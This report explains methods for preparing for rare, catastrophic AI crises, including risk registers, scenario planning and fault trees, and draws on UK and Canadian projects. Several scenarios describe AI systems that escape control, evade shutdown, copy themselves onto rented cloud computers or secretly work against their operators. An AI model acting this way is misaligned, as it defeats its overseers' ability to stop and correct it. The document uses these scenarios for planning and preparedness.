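# Scenario-building methods for unlikely but catastrophic AI crises

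## What is a low-probability, high-impact AI crisis, and why do ordinary risk rankings miss it?

A low-probability, high-impact AI crisis is an event that could not happen without AI, does severe harm across a whole society, and looks unlikely in any single year. There is no record of such events, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases. Governments, insurers, banks and AI companies still have to decide what to prepare for, and they use three kinds of method: scenario planning, red-team-style stress testing and expert elicitation.

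Not everyone accepts that these crises are "low-probability." Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that some forecasts now put the risks of advanced AI well above 1 in 100,000 a year, the minimum likelihood the British government has used for including a risk on its national list. The label is a convention, and most of the methods work whether or not it is accurate.

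Four kinds of event illustrate this class of crisis. An AI service shared by many institutions could fail, so that banks, hospitals and benefit offices all lose the same function at once. Attackers could use AI to disable infrastructure such as power or water. People could lose control of an AI system, which would then act against the wishes of those responsible for it and resist being stopped. A small group could use AI to seize power without many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs. Mengesha and colleagues build their scenarios around cyber attack, biological attack, loss of control and concentration of power. They leave out the failure of a shared service, though it comes closest to having a precedent. In July 2024, a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world.

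A crisis in this sense begins at an identifiable time. AI may also do harm slowly, by eroding jobs or trust in institutions over many years. The total harm could be larger, but emergency plans are unsuited to it. A crisis also has to reach beyond one firm, so a company's chatbot leaking its customers' records is an incident rather than a crisis. A useful test is whether central government would struggle to respond.

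### What a probability per year means

Planners usually state the chance of a rare event as a probability per year or as a return period, which is the inverse of that probability. A 1-in-200-year flood has a probability of 1/200, or 0.5%, in any given year. Despite its name, such a flood can recur within a few years or fail to occur for more than two centuries. If the chance each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.005, this gives about 4.9% over ten years, 22% over fifty and 63% over two hundred, so more than a third of 200-year periods have no such flood.

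A rare event can account for most of the expected harm. In an invented example, a software fault occurs in half of all years and costs £100 million each time, so its expected loss is £50 million a year. The failure of a shared AI service has a 1-in-200 chance each year and would cost £100 billion, so its expected loss is £500 million a year, ten times as much. But about 95% of decades would contain no such failure, so a ranking based on the last ten years' losses would usually put the software fault first.

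Both calculations need a value for p, and for rare events even good records give a shaky one. Jeffrey Love, a geomagnetism adviser at the US Geological Survey, described the problem with solar storms at a workshop that the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) records. Statistical models suggest that a storm like the one that brought down Quebec's power grid in 1989 should come about every 44 years, and storms like those of 1859 and 1921 every 500. But 1859 and 1921 are only 62 years apart. If the 500-year figure were right, the chance of seeing two or more such storms in a stretch of about 160 years would be roughly 4%. (Starting the clock at a storm exaggerates the surprise somewhat.)

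There is much less evidence for AI. Ten years without a crisis would be compatible, at the conventional 95% confidence level, with any annual probability from zero to 26%, and AI systems would have changed several times in those years.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as with dice or a life insurer's mortality tables, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for calculating them. Economists now call the second case Knightian uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is a broader term for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. AI crises seem to meet every part of this definition. Mengesha and colleagues cite expert timelines for advanced AI that differ by orders of magnitude, abilities that emerge abruptly, and failures that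 are hard to predict.

The ranking of a failure in the shared AI service therefore depends on which expert the officials happen to ask. Suppose one expert gives the service a 1-in-200 chance of failing each year and another gives it 1 in 100,000. Under the first estimate, the expected annual loss is £500 million, ten times that of the software fault. Under the second, it is £1 million, a fiftieth of the software fault's.

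A probability estimate that varies five-hundredfold depending on the expert is a poor basis for ranking risks. This is true even though, as a Bayesian statistician would point out, we are never completely ignorant of the odds, because anyone who has to bet will reveal some probability.

### How a national risk register works

A risk register sorts risks by such numbers. The UK's main one is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version, the National Risk Register. The 2019 edition held about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. For each risk, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a judgement that falls between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. After experts challenge the scenario, the department scores its likelihood and impact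 from one to five. In the 2019 edition, each extra point stood for a tenfold increase. The two scores place the risk on a grid. Risks in the red corner are likely to need their own plans, while generic arrangements can cover many of the others.

For AI, the rules for which risks enter the assessment matter more than the scores. Under the official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released among its evidence, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. (The guidance also gives this as 0.00001%, but 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%.) Deliberate attacks could qualify instead through credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. Officials could set a risk aside if a more likely one had similar effects, its description was too specific,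 or they had too little evidence to assess it. They scored only single events, not several emergencies at once.

The 1-in-100,000 floor probably does the least harm, though critics tend to focus on it. An event at the floor has a 0.01% chance of happening in a decade, and few people who worry about AI think a crisis is that unlikely. The demand for evidence is a higher barrier. An event with no precedent has no frequency data, so a department can leave it out without judging it improbable. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which draws on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton similarly complained to the Lords committee that the assessment did too little with risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

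The two-year horizon is also a serious obstacle because it hides growing dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some AI crisis is 1 in 1,000 this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one crisis is then 0.3% within two years, 3% within five and 72% within ten. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued that two years was too short for threats that rise year on year, and that the country should plan perhaps twenty years ahead.

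The government has since extended the period over which it judges accidents and natural hazards to five years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious risks are still judged over two years because malicious threats change faster. As a result, an accident and an attack with the same annual probability can receive different scores. A likelihood between 0.2% and 1% now scores 2, and one between 1% and 5% scores 3. A 1-in-200-year accident scores 3 because it has a 2.5% chance of happening within five years, while an equally likely attack scores 2 because its chance within two years is just under 1%. Everything under 0.2% scores 1, so an accident expected once in 3,000 years gets the same score as one expected once in a million years.

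Most AI crises are missing from the register because the government files AI under "chronic" risks, the long-term challenges that it assesses by a separate method. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register treats AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers loss-of-control scenarios. Those scenarios are therefore not ranked against floods and blackouts. The 2026 register does have a new entry for "digital resilience failure", prompted by the outage of July 2024, which comes close to the failure of a shared AI service. Departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI aggravate sudden emergencies. This requirement should cover a cyber attack that AI makes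 worse, but it is less likely to cover an event that only AI could cause.

### The case for ranking by likelihood

Officials have better reasons for working this way than critics sometimes acknowledge. A government cannot prepare separately for everything. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* summarises evidence from Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat behind the assessment from 2016 to 2020, that planning for several different pandemics would have taken too many resources and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". Common scales also let ministers compare a heatwave with a terrorist attack, which separate expert reports would not allow. Even Rees, a critic of the register, wanted a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because money is short.

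The officials' best argument is that a register can be useful without naming the right cause. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as power cuts, overloaded hospitals and blocked roads, so a country that can deal with those can also deal with causes it never imagined. Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria, an adviser at the OECD, told the National Academies workshop that the UK, the Netherlands and Sweden had all run planning exercises on this principle. On this view, the listed scenarios are samples, and leaving out an unlikely one does no great harm.

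### The pandemic that the UK planned for

COVID-19 tested that argument. Pandemic influenza had topped the UK's risk assessments since 2005. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his opening briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any given year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Expected deaths per year would be lower than the product of those figures, 22,500, because the 3% covers any pandemic, including mild ones, while the 750,000 deaths apply only to the reasonable worst case.

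The assessments contained two scenarios for human disease. In the 2019 edition, the pandemic influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill and 820,000 people would die. The scenario for any other new infectious disease assumed 200 deaths. The Department of Health and Social Care had taken the figure of 200 from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, even though its expert committee had called such an outbreak probable and warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that.

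Each scenario also included an assumption about the response. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, so planners took mass illness as given and prepared to cope with it. The other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak while it was small. Nobody worked out what contact tracing during a pandemic would require. COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus related to the SARS virus, but it spread on the scale of influenza. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her *Chair's statement* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Several witnesses and departments had called COVID-19 a black swan, an event beyond reasonable foresight. The inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already shown what such viruses could do.

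The mistake was to let one scenario stand for a whole class of events and then prepare for the details of that scenario. Ranking by likelihood did not hide the danger of a pandemic, since pandemics came top. A register that ignored likelihood but kept one scenario per risk could have led to the same mistake. Planners who write a single vivid story about an AI cyber attack, and buy only what that story calls for, would repeat it.

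The argument from common consequences is partly right. If an AI-assisted attack cuts the power, a hospital faces an ordinary blackout and its generators work as usual. But Mengesha and colleagues also imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Flood plans don't cover who would notice, which agency would take charge, or what law would let that agency order the machines shut down.

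The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment for the government in 2021 and advised against setting priorities mainly by likelihood. The inquiry agreed. The UK government (2025) replied that a reasonable worst case is still the right benchmark for general-purpose response. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, a method based on preparedness instead of likelihood, which is a form of planning by response capability.

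### Three families of method

Scenario planning is a way to explore what could happen. Planners choose the most important uncertainties and use them to build a few contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, as the UK's Government Office for Science did in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Even a crude version would have helped before COVID-19. Crossing the type of disease (influenza or something else) with the scale of the outbreak (contained or pandemic) gives four combinations, and the UK's assessments had covered two of them. The weakness of scenario planning is that it does not show whether any institution would cope with the futures it describes.

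In red-team-style stress testing, the organisers take a severe scenario as given and test whether an institution, plan or system holds up under it. Often they appoint a red team, people whose job is to attack the plan or play the adversary, and some AI companies now hold rehearsals of this sort. Santamaria described to the workshop a related Danish method for live emergencies, in which a "Pandora Cell" of experts works out how a crisis could get worse and gives its managers three to five specific things to watch for. The likelihood of the scenario hardly matters in a stress test, because a weakness found in an improbable scenario may be just as dangerous in a probable one. The choice of scenario does matter, since Britain could have rehearsed its influenza plan every year and still had no means of tracing contacts on a national scale.

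Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for estimating how likely the event is by obtaining and combining experts' judgements, often as probabilities. In one common form, the Delphi study, the experts answer in several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Elicitation can supply the number that an insurer needs to set a premium or a minister needs to divide a budget. Deep uncertainty affects it more than the other families of methods. There are no past crises to check the experts against, so close agreement among them could mean that they know something or only that they have all read the same papers.

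## How does scenario planning produce a set of AI futures?

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He studied nuclear war between superpowers, which had never happened, so he had no record to learn from. He wrote accounts of possible futures as if told by people living in them. Businesses took notice after Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, which coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning by 1981.

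Practice varies, but most projects go through the same steps:

1. Choose a question and a date, such as what the most capable AI will mean for Britain in 2030.
2. List the drivers, meaning everything that could shape the answer, from the supply of chips to public opinion.
3. Pick the critical uncertainties, the few drivers that matter most and that experts are least able to predict. Drivers that matter but are fairly certain go into the background of every scenario.
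4. Give each critical uncertainty two or more possible outcomes, and combine them.
5. Drop the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Choose a handful of the rest and write a narrative for each.
7. Test policies against every narrative.

The simplest version uses two uncertainties with two outcomes each. They give four combinations, which planners draw as the quarters of a square. AI projects use more uncertainties, and the number of combinations grows quickly, because n uncertainties with k outcomes each give kⁿ combinations. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32, nine give 512, and six uncertainties on a five-point scale give 15,625.

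Planners handle these numbers with morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and removing the self-contradictory ones. They judge pairs of outcomes instead of whole futures. Nine two-way uncertainties form 36 pairs, each with four possible pairings of outcomes, so the planners make 144 judgements instead of 512. Each pairing they reject rules out a quarter of all the combinations.

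Striking out combinations is also the riskiest step for anyone interested in rare events. Planners can safely drop combinations that contradict themselves, but they usually also drop those that merely seem implausible, and an unprecedented crisis may well seem implausible before it happens. Before 2020, filtering for plausibility could easily have removed a coronavirus pandemic from Britain's list.

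### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government for the scenarios and a companion paper on AI risks. Through desk research and workshops, the team identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI systems are, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and whether countries cooperate.

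The team then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes. For capability, these were gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and an early form of human-level AI that improves itself and sets its own goals. The office admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and planned to restore the detail later.

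Combining the possible outcomes of the uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The team wrote full narratives and scored the scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty only after the vote.

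The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it is likely. The set is also skewed towards troubled futures. The office deliberately left out largely benign ones, and none of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation.

By 2026 the scenarios needed replacing. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has six uncertainties because the team separated the loss of jobs from the use of AI. Each now runs from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 combinations, and the team doesn't seem to have gone through them all. Four of the five new scenarios are revised versions of old ones. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

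- In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI little autonomy, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, which helps small businesses and criminals alike.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee, but people still supervise most tasks and allied countries share safety standards.
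- In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but firms use it to replace staff on a large scale, and most of the profits go to companies abroad.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the leading system, which runs critical services, secretly aims to escape human control.

The narratives score the scenarios as follows.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
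|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the team thought plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026.

No scenario in the table combines the highest capability with open access. The first edition had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 on both. The update merged it into Take-Off, where developers have stopped releasing their models for download. A planner worried about attackers with very capable AI would probably want to restore the old scenario.

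### Why there are no probabilities and no British policies

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios and treats such estimates as outside its scope. It gives no explicit reason, but in a passage on deep uncertainty it argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty.

There is also a simpler obstacle. The scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real 2030 to mix elements of several, so probabilities for the five would not have to add up to 100%. Taken literally, each scenario is almost certain not to happen. Suppose that each of a scenario's six scores had an even chance of being right, independently of the others. All six would then be right one time in 64, and the narrative adds dozens of further details that could be wrong. (Readers tend to feel the opposite, because vivid detail makes a story seem more likely.)

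Because the scenarios come without likelihoods, they don't help an official divide a budget between preparing for Slow Burn and preparing for Take-Off. Showing the five side by side can also make them look equally likely, though the office never claims that they are.

The scenarios also leave out any new British government policy, because officials are meant to use them to test policies. If a scenario already included a licensing law for AI developers, officials couldn't use it to find out what such a law would change. The office accepts that it is implausible for the government to introduce no new policy until 2030.

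The rule is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, which include Britain, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. The rule can also mislead, as a similar omission did in Britain's influenza scenario. A department that reads the AI scenarios but never adds its own policies to them could come to see the harm as inevitable.

To avoid this, the office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In policy stress testing, they check how one policy would perform in each of the five scenarios. In the third exercise, they add an unexpected shock to a scenario and see which plans it would disrupt.

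To see how a policy stress test works, suppose a department wants a single company's AI to process all benefit claims. In Slow Burn, the plan works, but the savings are modest because staff still have to step in. In Augmented Growth, it works well until the system fails, and by then many workers can't do their jobs without AI. In Open Frontier, attacks and outages are frequent, but a replacement model is cheap and easy to find. In Transformation Economy, recession-level unemployment has pushed up the number of claims, and a replacement is hard to find because two American companies hold nearly the whole market. In Take-Off, the system may be working against the people who run it, and their repairs may only appear to succeed.

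Keeping some staff who can process claims by hand would help in all five scenarios. A second supplier would help in most of them but might be useless in Take-Off, where both suppliers could depend on the same system. Officials could reach both conclusions without knowing which scenario is most likely.

### Two other ways to choose

Other teams have used the same basic procedure but made different choices. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine by looking for factors that were causally independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which another factor already covered.

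Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. Automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Powerful downloadable models count as a yes if developers have released at least one that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train. This is an advantage over the British scores, because someone could check in 2030 which answers were right, whereas it would be much harder to say whether adoption had reached a 3 or a 4.

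Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it rejected an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as such a high priority. That judgement removes 128 combinations, and it could be wrong.

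The team also ruled out a world with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These two conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, as the team implicitly assumed, but both can be true if it is Chinese.

The team also left out worlds where powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these worlds unlikely. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and wrote them up year by year.

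Twenty outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the set of scenarios. The team had assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict, but wrote a second ending after experts suggested that a long standoff was also possible. The team considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and not ask which was most probable.

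The Canadian project was much smaller. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, from many leading developers to just one. The organisers then chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

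The organisers made little effort to remove implausible futures. They favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. They kept two in which people control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, though they thought such control highly unlikely. Some companies and policymakers are aiming for this control, so the organisers wanted officials to see what would follow if they succeeded.

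| Project | Uncertainties | Possible combinations | How the team chose | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first edition | 5, with 2 outcomes each | 32 | Checks on pairs left 13, then experts voted | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Revised four earlier scenarios and added one | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | Checks on pairs and triplets, then grouping | About 10 |
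| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 3, with 5, 2 and 3 outcomes | 30 | Organisers favoured extreme and neglected cases | 5 |

The Canadian approach has considerable merit for planning against unlikely catastrophes, because a future that officials find far-fetched may reveal more about where a government is unprepared than one they already expect. But the choice of scenarios depends heavily on the organisers, who prepared them before the participants arrived. The British vote gave more people a say, but voting may favour futures that most experts already find reasonable.

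### Whole worlds instead of crises

All these sets are limited for emergency planners because they mostly describe what the world is like by a certain date rather than how a crisis unfolds on a particular day. In Open Frontier, for example, AI systems escape their operators, evade shutdown and cause service outages. An official who wanted to rehearse one of those outages would still have to decide which system failed, who noticed first, how quickly the failure spread and who had the authority to switch the system off.

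The procedure tends to leave out the events that start crises, because good critical uncertainties are broad and largely independent of one another, while these events are usually narrow and sudden. The Centre for Future Generations' original list of 25 factors included a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan, a global recession and the security of AI companies against theft. It dropped all three from its core nine because they act through other factors. Authors bring some triggers back when they write the narratives, and one of the centre's scenarios includes an invasion of Taiwan, but the method doesn't ensure that this happens.

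The scenarios are only a starting point. The Government Office for Science kept them deliberately broad and encourages departments to write their own "stress-test narratives" by asking what each scenario would mean for their area. This division of labour is sensible because a central team cannot know how every hospital or benefit office works, and a common set of scenarios keeps departments from planning for incompatible futures.

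The worlds also affect how a crisis would unfold. The failure of a widely used AI service would probably do more damage in Transformation Economy, where almost everyone depends on two companies, than in Open Frontier, which has many suppliers. Planners can also start with a crisis they have already written and check whether it could happen in each world.

However, the office's main example of a department doing this work, as the office describes it, does not include a crisis narrative that follows a particular emergency from first cause to final harm. The Department of Health and Social Care kept the six uncertainties but treated high AI capability as a given, because it expected advanced AI to exist and wanted to know how the health system would use it. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators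 and others about the results. This gave it more detailed futures for health and care, which could help it find weak points in its strategy.

The department assumed high capability, so it also set aside the Open Frontier scenario, even though that scenario includes serious cyber attacks and AI-caused outages. These could badly disrupt a hospital without superhuman AI.

The office's guidance on low-probability shocks does not fill the gap either. Its example of an event that nobody expects is universal support for industry safety standards, which would be surprising but not an emergency. Departments need an additional method to derive crisis narratives from these worlds.

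### Does scenario planning change what people decide?

This work is worthwhile only if it changes someone's judgement, and few experiments have tested whether it does. Two early ones reached opposite conclusions about confidence. As Phadnis and colleagues recount, Schoemaker found in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident in their long-range forecasts than a control group. The second result is less welcome, but it came from a stronger design, because Schoemaker had no control group.

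Later experiments tested how scenario planning affects decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch, though how much it helped depended on their earlier performance.

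Phadnis and colleagues studied experts rather than students, in one-day workshops at three American transport agencies. Company executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They answered the same questions three times: a few days before the workshop, after studying one scenario through a brochure and a video of an imaginary newscast from 2037, and after hearing about all the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned people to scenarios within each type of organisation, but they had no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice.

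*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgements after seeing all the scenarios. Their overall confidence hardly moved. They gave the highest level of confidence to 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 afterwards, because 51 judgements had fallen from that level and 50 had risen to it. At a port, average confidence was 81% both before and after.

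They conclude that scenarios do not reliably correct overconfidence, which seems right. But without a control group, it is impossible to know how many of the 189 changes the scenarios caused. People who answer the same questionnaire twice often change some of their answers anyway, and such inconsistency would produce roughly equal movement up and down.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Among judgements at the port that changed after a single scenario, 63% moved in favour of the investment when it was useful in that scenario, compared with 47% overall. When it was wasteful, 69% moved against it, compared with 53% overall. The content of a scenario therefore seems to matter, but the evidence is partly circular because the same experts voted on which investments counted as useful. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as the whole group to change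 their judgement.

This is a good reason to give officials more than one scenario. A minister who reads only Take-Off may favour whatever looks useful in that scenario.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several scenarios made people want to keep their options open. Before it, the 27 experts chose the least flexible way of investing, committing to specific projects, in 65% of their answers. Afterwards they chose it in 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is probably the most encouraging result for AI planning, where a commitment that suits one future could be a serious mistake in another. But the result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated all 351 answers as independent even though each expert gave 13 of them.

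In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) also call for better evidence and argue that the pandemic has made the need more pressing. They ran three controlled experiments related to scenario planning and planned to report the findings separately.

None of the experiments described here followed a decision for years to see whether it turned out well. One study of companies linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to use it.

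Evidence about real outcomes therefore consists mostly of stories. In one that Phadnis and colleagues retell, a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron considered scenarios in which it could not rely on Enron for growth. It reduced its dependence and survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. As advocates of the method promise, the managers did not need to predict the collapse. But nobody seems to have counted the organisations that held similar exercises and failed anyway.

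## What belongs in the narrative of a single crisis, and what should be left out?

A crisis narrative needs the details that determine whether the harm happens, but the writer can cut most of the others. The managers of the credit union that survived Enron's collapse, for example, did not need to imagine the accounting fraud behind it.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt methods from nuclear power, aviation and other industries to AI. They describe a complete narrative as having five parts: the initiating event that starts the crisis, the preconditions that must already be in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers (safeguards that could stop the crisis), and the final harm. Intermediate events include people's mistakes as well as technical faults. The scenario writer should say whether each barrier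 holds or fails.

Published AI scenarios rarely cover the whole route from source to harm. AI companies test what their models can do, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the results describe only a precondition for harm. They don't show who would use the model, what else that person would need or which safeguards would have to fail.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts from a shorter outline of hazard, event and consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This outline is enough to name a risk, but emergency planners also need to know the barriers, because those are often what they can strengthen.

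Here is an invented example, a payments crisis, with the role of each link:

1. **Precondition:** Payment firms and benefits offices depend on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and all the agents run on one supplier's model.
2. **Initiating event:** The supplier issues a faulty update, and the agents start to reject valid payments.
3. **Failed barrier:** The backup systems share the fault.
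4. **Failed barrier:** Few staff can still do the work by hand.
5. **Intermediate event:** Wages and benefits go unpaid for ten days.
6. **Final harm:** Households without savings cannot buy food.

Causal order can differ from chronological order. The staff who knew how to process payments may have left years before the update, but their absence matters only once the backups fail.

### Working forwards and backwards

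An event tree starts from the initiating event and works forwards. At each barrier, it splits into one branch where the barrier holds and another where it fails. For the payments crisis, it looks like this:

```
Faulty update: agents reject valid payments
├─ Backups work → payments resume within hours
└─ Backups share the fault
   ├─ Enough staff → most people get paid a few days late
   └─ Too few staff → no wages or benefits for ten days
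      ├─ Household has savings → hardship, but people can eat
      └─ Household has none → it cannot buy food
```

The narrative follows the lowest branch at every split. The other branches are worth drawing because they show how much each barrier would have helped. With working backups, the crisis would have ended within hours, but even with trained staff, many people would have waited for days.

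A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards, so it can reveal ways to reach that harm that an event tree would miss, because an event tree covers only one initiating event. To build a fault tree, the author repeatedly asks what would have to be true for this to happen, and joins the answers with AND if all are necessary or OR if any one would be enough.

In the example, households cannot buy food if they have no savings AND no money arrives. No money arrives if the agents reject valid payments AND the backups fail AND too few staff can do the work by hand. The agents might reject valid payments because of a faulty update OR because an attacker tampered with the model OR because they misread a new fraud rule.

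Each OR adds another route to the harm. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause it. Replacing the faulty update with a tampered model, and changing nothing else, gives another minimal cut set. A government could block one of the three routes by making suppliers test their updates more carefully, or all three by making firms keep enough trained staff.

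The choice between AND and OR needs care. Touzet and colleagues illustrate fault trees with a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, joining four conditions with one AND and two ORs but no brackets. On the usual reading, a recommendation algorithm that amplifies the content would be enough on its own, which they presumably don't mean. Prose can easily hide the same ambiguity.

Engineers often combine the two trees in a bow-tie diagram, with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is the loss of control over a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left, such as limits on computing power, are meant to prevent the event, while barriers on the right, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown, can only limit the damage.

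All these diagrams work best when causes run in one direction. Chin contrasts such linear risks with non-linear ones, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex and tightly connected system, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended. Feedback loops are also hard to show in a tree, though a systems map can show them. In the payments crisis, for example, people who hear about missing wages might rush to withdraw cash, and the empty cash machines would then frighten others into doing the same.

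### Which links are core

To find the core causal chain, the author deletes one link, leaves the others as they are, and asks whether the harm still follows. If it does, the deleted link is not part of the core.

The author first has to say how large the harm is. Some households would go hungry even if the supplier served only one payment firm in twenty, so a harm worded that loosely doesn't require dependence on a single supplier. That dependence is probably essential if the harm is that a million households cannot buy food.

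The other links also pass the test. Without the faulty update, the agents would keep paying people. If the backups worked, payments would resume within hours, and if enough staff could take over, most people would get their money before they ran out of food. A delay of one day instead of ten would cause trouble but little hunger. If every household had a month's savings, nearly all could wait for payments to resume.

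Suppose an early draft had four more details: the update came out just before Christmas, the supplier had recently lost its chief engineer, the responsible minister was abroad, and a false rumour blamed foreign hackers. None of these belongs in the core, because the harm would happen without them. Some may still matter. For example, a crisis at Christmas could be harder to manage.

The test also removes contextual factors, which are broader conditions that change how likely, fast or severe the crisis is. A good analyst would want to keep these somewhere.

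| Contextual factor | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Cost pressure | How many firms choose the same cheap supplier and stop training staff to process payments |
| Failover testing, or rehearsing the switch to a backup | The chance that firms discover the shared fault in advance |
| Cash use | How many people have money at home, and how easily the government could pay them in cash |
| Household savings | How many households run out of money, and how soon |
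| Public trust | Whether people wait calmly or empty the shops and cash machines |

Household savings appear in both the core and the table. The core requires that a million households have too little money to last ten days. Whether the true number is two million or five million affects the scale of the crisis, so the exact number is contextual.

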